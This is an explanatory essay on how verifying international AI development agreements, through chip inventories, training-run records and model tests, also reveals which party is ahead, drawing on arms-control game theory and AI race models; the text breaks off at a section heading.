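# Verifying AI agreements and revealing who is ahead

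## Why proof of compliance also reveals strength

An agreement to limit or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would bind competitors, whether states or the companies that build the most capable models. Each would want to check that the others were keeping to the terms, which is called verification. But an inspection thorough enough to show that a party obeys a limit usually also reveals other things, including how strong that party is. Governments recognised this problem early in the Cold War.

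Recent proposals set limits at different stages of making a model. Training a leading system takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and this processing capacity is known as compute. Some rules would govern the chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters.

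Other rules would govern training runs, typically those above a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both dangerous research and the scale of training.

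An agreement can also limit what a model is able to do. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, proposed that AI labs agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of safeguards required before anyone passes each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity expresses the same quantity as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. Such an agreement, to slow down or to stop at agreed limits until developers have shown safeguards, is called a pacing agreement.

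The parties want proof because restraint puts a party at a disadvantage if others do not practise it. A state that takes care while its rivals do not may still face the dangers of their systems, and will have weakened its own industry, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Altman and Brockman similarly argued for shared rules because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind, though their post did not specify who would check compliance. Proof here means something less than certainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that makes one party more confident that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

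Unilateral monitoring means looking for violations without the rival's help, through satellites, espionage or public sources. Treaties call the lawful technical part of this "national technical means". Cooperative monitoring is monitoring that the watched party permits or assists, through inspections, installed sensors and reports. These reports include data exchanges, in which parties regularly share declared numbers, locations or technical data.

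### What a check exposes besides compliance

In 1951 the CIA studied disarmament proposals and asked which side would gain more from the "collateral" information that inspectors picked up. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cites the study. Collateral information is anything a check reveals besides whether a party kept the rule. There are several kinds, and they cause harm in different ways.

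Relative standing is how far ahead of or behind a rival a party is, in compute, capability or rate of progress. A rival who knows this gap can better judge whether to hurry, bargain or stop competing. Military vulnerabilities are facts that help an enemy attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to strike it. Trade secrets are the methods that made a party strong, and a rival who obtains them can catch up by copying. Among the things AI companies could lose, Baker and colleagues mention model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), algorithms, and training and user data. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)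 reports that the company did so to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

Relative standing is often especially hard to keep out of a compliance check, because the rule may limit the same quantity that determines who is ahead. An inspector may confirm a chip count without reading anyone's code, but comparing two parties' chip counts still ranks them. Checking a capability limit can also reveal who is ahead. In December 2026, after OpenAI published its pretraining loss, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by releasing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that labs rarely share such data. A curve like this could help to show that a lab is still short of an agreed limit, but competitors can also use it to see how far the lab has come and how fast it is moving.

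States can have reason to hide both weakness and strength. Britain refused arms inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run low. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev on states that conceal military strength, even when doing so leads to war, because an opponent who knew of it would take effective countermeasures. Strategic ambiguity, or deliberately leaving rivals unsure of one's strength, can therefore suit a party that is ahead as well as one that is behind.

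### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals would pay for an arms race when they could in principle negotiate the settlement it would produce and keep the money. They argue that inspections are dangerous because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal information that a rival can exploit. This is the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, explains little on its own, because a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

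In their model, two states bargain over a set of disputed issues in repeated rounds. The arming state, B, may invest in new arms in any round. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). The monitoring state, A, either offers B a settlement for the round or takes a costly action against it, which could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Both states value a payoff in the next round at δ (delta) times the same payoff now, with δ below 1.

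B also decides whether to stay closed to monitoring or to open up. If B invests while closed, A's spies and satellites detect the investment with probability τ, which is higher if B is open. A may miss an investment but never detects one that did not happen. Openness can also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, which produces the trade-off.

If inspections revealed nothing about B's strength, a deal would always be possible, however great B's temptation to cheat. With enough access, A would see any cheating at once and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. Meanwhile, both states would save the cost of arming, and B would have no reason to refuse the inspectors.

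When openness would weaken a state militarily, the state may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide from them. In the model's equilibrium without a deal, both sides know that B is arming, and B still refuses inspection. Coe and Vaynman stress in their online appendix that B does so only to preserve its advantage in a conflict. A refusal is thus poor evidence of cheating, although senior American officials read Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons before the 2003 war.

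### The least detection that deters

Consider first a deal without any cooperative monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward on discovering that B has cheated. Such a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is the surplus, the value the deal creates for the two sides together over what they would get if it collapsed. *G* is what B gains from successful arming, compared with what B would get if A caught and punished it. The right side is B's incentive to arm, which is the discounted gain weighted by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what B stands to lose. The square brackets hold the probability that A finds out, either because the new arms appear (λ) or because the attempt fails and A detects it anyway, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

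The following values are illustrative and describe no real arsenal: δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, *k* = 0.1, *S* = 2 and *G* = 5. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2 = 0.36 + 1.44τ. For the loss to at least match the temptation, τ must be at least 0.44 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.31. A monitor that catches roughly three in ten covert investments is enough, because B forfeits the whole surplus when A catches it.

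However, the minimum detection probability is sensitive to the speed and value of cheating. If the chance of success per round doubles to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the minimum rises to about 0.91. If the gain from arming doubles to 10 instead, it rises to about 0.93. An agreement needs monitoring that misses very little if a secret effort to develop the technology could succeed quickly and success would matter a great deal. Many people expect advanced AI to be such a technology.

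For AI, the minimum monitoring required may also rise while the agreement is in force. In Gan's model of an American and Chinese pause, both sides keep accumulating chips, so a secret advance would take less time to reach the frozen frontier with each passing month. A follower that would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause would need 5.74 months two years later. The other side then has less time to respond, and deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. Under Gan's illustrative assumptions, voluntary cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9 of the pause, or through month 31.8 if monitoring takes half the resources. The model counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, not the harm transparency does to a side's security. Including that harm would presumably make cooperation fail sooner.

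### The most openness that is safe

If A's unilateral monitoring falls short of the minimum needed for a deal to work, B has to open up, but only to a point. The more A sees, the more it could gain by abandoning the deal and using what it has learned to attack or build up arms. B's alternative is to expel the inspectors and start arming. A deal has to give each side at least what its alternative is worth. Past some level of openness, the two alternatives together are worth more than the total value available to divide, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

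In symbols, Coe and Vaynman's ceiling is the largest τ that satisfies

1 + δ*W*ᴬ(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*W*ᴮ + (1 − λ)*V*ᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *W*ᴬ(τ) is the value to A of a conflict begun while B is open, *W*ᴮ is the value to B of being newly armed, and *V*ᴮ is B's expected value if it breaks off the deal and its first attempt at arming fails. The right side is the value of the disputed issues over all rounds. The 1 on the left is the current round, which the parties have already settled by the time B can break out. Only *W*ᴬ(τ) changes with openness, and the more steeply it rises, the lower the ceiling on openness and the more severe the trade-off. If it rises steeply enough, even a little access exceeds the ceiling.

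A deal with inspections is possible only when the minimum level of access does not exceed the ceiling. If the minimum is 0.31 and the ceiling is 0.5, the parties can agree on any level in between. But if the ceiling is 0.2, no level satisfies both sides, because any inspection strict enough to reassure A would also reveal so much that A would rather exploit the findings than honour the deal. B foresees this and keeps the inspectors out. Negotiating over where inspectors may go and how much notice they must give cannot help in this case. The appendix shows that much the same holds when both states can arm and both monitor.

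The theory yields three predictions:

- Where unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat, rivals make a deal without inspections.
- Where it is not, but inspections can reach the required level without endangering the inspected side, they make a deal with inspections.
- Where the necessary inspections would endanger the inspected side, they make no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find these patterns in the arms talks between the world wars, in Iraq after 1991 and in the Cold War. They add that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases are, but not how much arming the trade-off caused, since a negotiation can fail for several reasons at once.

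The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without searching the whole country. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that could take place on many military bases and pass for conventional explosives testing. A ban on producing the material therefore needs far less intrusive inspections than a ban on weaponising it. The trade-off is also less severe for a state with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, because it has fewer secrets near what inspectors come to see.

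AI is a mixed case by these tests. The largest training runs need big industrial sites, many of them owned by companies, which should make monitoring easier and safer. But the same chips serve civilian and military purposes, and a data centre holds weights, algorithms and data in the same place where an inspector would have to check the computation.

The model assumes that both sides already know the balance of power and that openness simply adds to A's prospects in a conflict. It combines standing, vulnerabilities and trade secrets in a single term, *W*ᴬ(τ), so it cannot separate the harm from revealing standing from the harm from revealing the other two. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state would already have disclosed anything whose disclosure helps it, so inspections reveal only what hurts it. This leaves out the possibility that an inspection might calm a rival who had feared something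 worse, by providing information that the inspected state could not have made believable on its own.

### How more information can leave a party worse off

A deal can fail because one side would learn too much. This may seem odd, because free information does no harm to a person deciding alone. The statistician Leonard Savage explained that such a person can always ignore the information and act as before. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by looking first, provided that looking is free. The principle holds within the standard theory of rational choice, but Wheeler argues in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that there are exceptions for people whose uncertainty is too vague to express as a single probability.

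It fails among rivals, because they respond to what they think one knows. Wheeler illustrates this with a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne. The world is in one of two states, each with probability one half. Player 1 chooses between trust and caution. Player 2 can share, or can try to take advantage of player 1 by going left or going right. Only right works in state 1, and only left works in state 2. With Osborne's one free number set at a quarter, the payoffs in state 1 are these, player 1's first:

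| | Share | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Caution | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.75 |

In state 2 the columns for left and right change places.

When neither player knows the state, player 2 does best by sharing. If player 1 trusts, sharing gives player 2 a payoff of 2, while guessing left or right gives 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If player 1 is cautious, sharing gives player 2 0.5, compared with 0.375 for guessing. Player 1 can work this out and therefore trusts, so each player gets 2.

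Now suppose player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows this. Player 2 will always choose the direction that works, since 3 is more than 2 and 0.75 is more than 0.5. Player 1 expects this and turns cautious, because trust would now earn 0 and caution earns 1. Player 2 ends with 0.75 instead of 2. Both players are worse off, even though the information was accurate and player 2 gave up nothing to get it.

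Player 2 cannot fix this by promising to ignore what it knows, because player 1 has no reason to believe the promise. If player 2 had learned the state without player 1 knowing, player 1 would still have trusted and player 2 would have taken 3. This is one difference between espionage and an agreed inspection. A country may not know what a spy has found, but a country that admits inspectors knows they are there and can guess what they will learn.

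The monitoring state in Coe and Vaynman's model resembles player 2. It would gain from a deal, but it never gets to inspect because it cannot commit to not using what it would learn from inspections. It would do better if it could learn only whether its rival complies. Selective disclosure is a procedure designed to reveal a chosen fact, such as compliance, and as little else as possible.

The simplest version is a third party that inspects everything and reports only whether the state is keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off, but only if both sides trust the inspectors. One side may suspect the inspectors of hiding violations, while the other may fear that its adversary will infiltrate them, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement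 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes the opposite approach. Under its draft treaty, the coalition's technical body would give the two leading powers, the United States and China, everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, so that each could verify the other's compliance itself.

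## What monitoring a limit on AI training would disclose

What inspectors learn about a rival depends on the evidence an agreement requires. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and let monitors follow it. The agreement is meant to keep either side from being surprised, and both could continue to train larger models.

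Daley thinks both governments might want this if they expect development to continue and doubt that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. If a large lead would be decisive, the leading country has little reason to warn the other of its progress. Daley assumes a shared interest exists and asks what verification would involve.

National law would require AI labs, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would check specified records against chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. Daley expects monitors to want information about chip inventories, the connections between chips, utilisation, network traffic and the training itself. Other verification proposals add power readings and tests of the finished models.

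### What monitors would measure and what a rival could infer

A chip inventory sets an upper limit on what a party could train. Inspectors can count chips, note their types and install cameras to confirm that none leave the building (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The count covers only the chips that inspectors know about, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that at least hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips have no known owner. A rival who sees the count learns the other side's total compute, and can work out its rate of growth after a second count. The chip types also reveal which generation of hardware the country can buy or make, which is sensitive for China while American export controls apply.

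The connections between chips determine how many of them can work on one model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model for users exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside, fast enough to send out text but too slow for a large training run shared with other groups. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code. But a rival who knows the wiring also knows the largest training run the country could carry out, which it couldn't learn from a chip count alone.

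Power readings show whether a cluster is running, so monitors can use them to confirm that a site is idle. It is harder to tell training from other work by power use, particularly if a state is trying to disguise the training. Power is more useful for estimating a cluster's size. OpenAI has disclosed a computing capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that this was equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for compute.

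Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Monitors might want this figure for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data centre logs its work and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A rival could use the same figure to judge the other side's engineering skill and spare capacity.

Monitors can use network traffic to check those logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that taps the data entering and leaving a cluster and keeps evidence for later checks. Someone who saw the timing and volume of that traffic might work out when a training run began or how much of the cluster was serving customers.

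Workload records are the most direct evidence of whether a run crossed the threshold, since they include its length and total number of operations. Verifiers could repeat a sample of the work to confirm the records, but only in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code. Daley warns that even if the code stays secret, a series of summary reports could reveal how often a lab runs experiments.

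Full records would reveal much more, because the final training runs that produce released models use only a minority of research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs accounted for about 10 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12 and 23 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Much of the rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never release. A rival who learned which experiments had failed could skip them and catch up at a fraction of the cost.

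Daley's agreement counts operations, so it does not strictly need model tests. Monitors might still want to test whether models trained below the threshold have become as capable as those it was meant to catch. The results would show how advanced a party is more directly than any of the other evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the company's pretraining loss helped competitors by showing them where it stood. A party that wanted to hide its strength could submit a weaker model, so testers would also have to confirm that they had the right one.

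### From operations to months

Suppose monitors find 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. The chips train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. The run then uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

For scale, Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

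If the rival declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the first country has used about 3.5 times as much compute. A growth rate turns that ratio into time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The number of months it takes to grow by a factor *r* at a yearly rate *g* is

12 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(*g*)

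If *r* is 3.5 and *g* is 5, the lead is about nine months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the growth rate, *g*, is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a lead of between eight and eleven months.

This estimate depends heavily on utilisation. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that chips typically achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their maximum speed in the first stage of training. A rival who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could therefore estimate only that the run used between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the lead was between two and eight months. If the agreement's threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would have to be declared anywhere in that range, so disclosing the utilisation figure would reveal a good deal about who is ahead without helping to verify compliance.

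### Why nine months could be wrong

The leading developers have typically taken nine months to increase training compute by that factor. A particular rival may take longer. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. A country whose training compute grew at that pace would need 16 months to match the larger run.

A count of operations also leaves out how well a lab uses them. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study estimating that this efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of ten each year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to fifty.

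If efficiency improved tenfold a year and a follower's compute also grew fivefold, its effective compute would grow by a factor of 50 a year. The follower would reach the leader's present level in just under four months. Across Epoch AI's interval, the time ranges from about three months to six and a half. Multiplying the two rates is crude, because some efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, but it shows how much the estimate can vary.

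Followers may gain even faster, since they are reproducing what another lab has already shown to be possible. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data. A gap in operations can therefore overstate how far behind a follower is, though it can also understate it if the leader has better methods as well as more chips.

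Another difficulty is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. An agreement could count the operations used at this stage, but a single total would not show how a lab divided them or what it gained from each part.

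Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model compute for longer on each problem. Daley points out that this can add capabilities without a new training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A rival monitoring only training would miss that growth.

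Chip inventories are also misleading, because many of the chips are used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A country with twice as many chips as its rival may have no more left for research if it also has many more users. In an emergency, though, its government could move suitable chips from serving those users to training. An inventory is therefore a better guide to how much computing power a country could mobilise than to how far ahead it is now.

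Finally, converting a lead into months assumes that progress is steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. By that measure, a one-month lead in late 2026 represents far more progress than one in 2024. A government might still act on a figure like nine months, because it is simple and comes from verified data.

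### A stricter agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require countries to disclose much more. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which rules out both runs in the example, the larger of which is about 350 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Countries could continue training models that predate the agreement, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

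Before a monitored run begins, the country has to show the coalition's technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. They may not take data or storage devices away, but the technical body can request copies of the model during training and when it is finished.

The chip rules require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country submits a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Verification at the sites can include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network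 measurements, and reruns of declared work.

The register would let the two countries compare their compute about four times a year. The technical body passes everything on to both governments, so neither could keep its position private. Because the treaty bans large training runs, a country with more chips could not use them to build a better model while the treaty held, but it could build one sooner than the other country if the agreement collapsed.

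The register would also tell each government where the other's data centres are. MIRI's commentary counts it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, but a government afraid of attack would object for the same reason. The draft partly allows for this, since sensitive sites could give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. The commentary concedes that this unequal treatment might seem unfair.

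The training code might be less valuable to a rival than the amount of access suggests. Monitored runs may use only techniques from an approved list, so both sides would already know the methods, and the runs would be far smaller than those of leading models. Under Daley's agreement, monitors would see less, but they would be watching the most advanced runs in progress, and records of those runs could expose methods that still give a lab its lead.

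### Whether fear and doubt must feed each other

Daley argues that the risk of disclosure can set off a feedback loop in which better monitoring technology leaves less room for a deal. A government that fears what its rival might infer restricts the data it provides. The rival then has less evidence of compliance and more reason for doubt. Better analysis can recover some of the missing evidence, but it also lets the rival learn more from the data it receives, which makes the first government more cautious. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubt and demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the original fear.

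AI makes the fear of disclosure harder to ease because a rival can store data and analyse it later with better systems. A government has to consider what its records might reveal in several years as well as what they reveal today.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to discuss the role of domestic politics. Instruments can reduce doubt about compliance, but politicians decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from their measurements. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered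 in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

The loop can stop early, because withholding data creates doubt only if the data bear on compliance. In the worked example, a country could keep its utilisation secret and monitors would still know that it had to declare the run. This would not work for a run closer to the threshold. With half as many chips, the run would come to 0.65 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 15 per cent utilisation and 1.7 × 10²⁶ at 40 per cent, so monitors would need the utilisation figure to know whether the country had broken the rule.

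In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses some violations, so a government with enough monitoring to deter cheating can stop asking for more access, even if some doubt remains. Governments can also narrow the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the 1963 test ban treaty by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify and required intrusive inspection.

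Daley's evidence supports the individual steps better than the whole loop. He combines findings from separate studies of arms control and gives no case in which all the steps followed one another. The loop would keep growing only if each round of doubt produced a larger demand than the last, and he does not estimate whether it would. To slow the process, he proposes what he calls filterability, a form of selective disclosure in which the inspected party can also check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also proposes that both sides test what the instruments detect and leak before governments commit to positions. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether filterability would hold up against a determined state.

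Improving algorithms are a more persistent source of pressure, because they would force governments to renegotiate even a settled agreement. If efficiency rises tenfold in a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁵ to cover models of the same ability. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 29 days to reach 10²⁵. Each time the threshold fell, monitors would have to search more sites, including smaller ones, and the two governments would have to negotiate access again.

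## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

A government that learns it is nine months behind may try to catch up by spending less time making its system safe. Game theorists have asked whether knowing a rival's position raises the chance of an accident that harms everyone. Their answers differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about how reliably the leader wins and whether competitors can respond to each other during the race.

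### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

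A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap of Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its riskier AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

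*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower would have to drop its own safety level to 0.2 to overtake, and winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with just under 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get from losing.

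With a gap of 0.6 the formula gives 1.2, so the leader takes full precautions. The follower could still overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.4, but it does better by letting the leader win, because a safe AI built by the leader is worth 0.5 to it. Two teams that find they are exactly level both cut their safety to zero.

To compare levels of information, Armstrong and colleagues had to average over the possible gaps between teams, so they drew each team's capability at random between 0 and µ (mu). A high µ means that capability matters much more than risk-taking. They then considered two other conditions. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with two teams it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Under no information, teams do not know even their own capability, and both choose µ/(2*e*), again up to 1.

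For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams have no information, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and on how much capability matters (µ). At maximum enmity, private information is at least as safe as public information. At lower enmity, public information can be safer if capability matters little. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that danger increases the more teams know, but the first row of the table is an exception.

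The order changes because the risk has a different cause in each case. Under private information, weak teams take risks, so a two-team race is dangerous only if both teams are weak. Under public information, a leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they both are. As µ rises, the probability that both teams are weak falls faster than the probability that they are close.

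An agreement on AI could not create the no-information condition, because a leading lab in 2026 knows its own chips, training runs and test results. Armstrong and colleagues defended that condition in 2013 by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Monitoring would move the parties from something like private information towards public information, and in the model that change can make the race either more or less dangerous.

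### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of their model but let luck play a part. They considered two states and added a parameter, *m*, for decisiveness, which is how reliably better performance wins the race. If a state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

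1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*))

where exp is the exponential function. A lead of 0.2 wins 60 per cent of the time if *m* is 2 and 88 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

In this model, revealing capabilities can make a race less dangerous or more so. If states discover that the gap is wide, the follower has little to gain from reducing safety, and both may compete less. If they discover that it is narrow, they may drastically reduce safety to get ahead.

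Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 per cent when *m* is 10, but only to 55 per cent when *m* is 2. So as luck matters more, states that know they are level become more careful quickly. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly, and weak ones keep taking risks because they fear being behind.

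Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44. In it, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6, and safer when it is below. At that threshold, a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77 per cent of the time. The figure of 6 applies only to this example. With the same enmity and µ, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49 per cent in both conditions, so a slightly lower µ would make public information safer even in a race without luck.

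Historical examples suggest that knowing a rival's position can speed up a race or calm it. In 1957 the Soviet launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme, which he had given low priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret in the 1970s and 1980s without setting off a race. In other cases, knowledge would have calmed a competitor. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

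These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. For example, prestige gave Eisenhower a reason to respond to Sputnik, and South Africa's programme posed little threat to the superpowers' position.

The history of the bomb also suggests that decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon. Spending rose, and the project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had earlier feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

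Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a race, when research is unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer near the end. It is hard to tell which stage AI has reached because decisiveness is difficult to measure. The steady relation between compute and pretraining loss suggests that resources now turn into results fairly predictably. But followers have repeatedly matched leading models with far less compute, so being ahead at one moment may have little effect on who wins.

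In their model, the race is also more dangerous if the loser adds to the risk by running hazardous tests of its own. Precautions then slow only the state that takes them, but other states share the benefit. This arguably resembles AI development more than a race in which only the winner's system can cause harm, since several developers train powerful models at the same time.

### When rivals can slow down or stop

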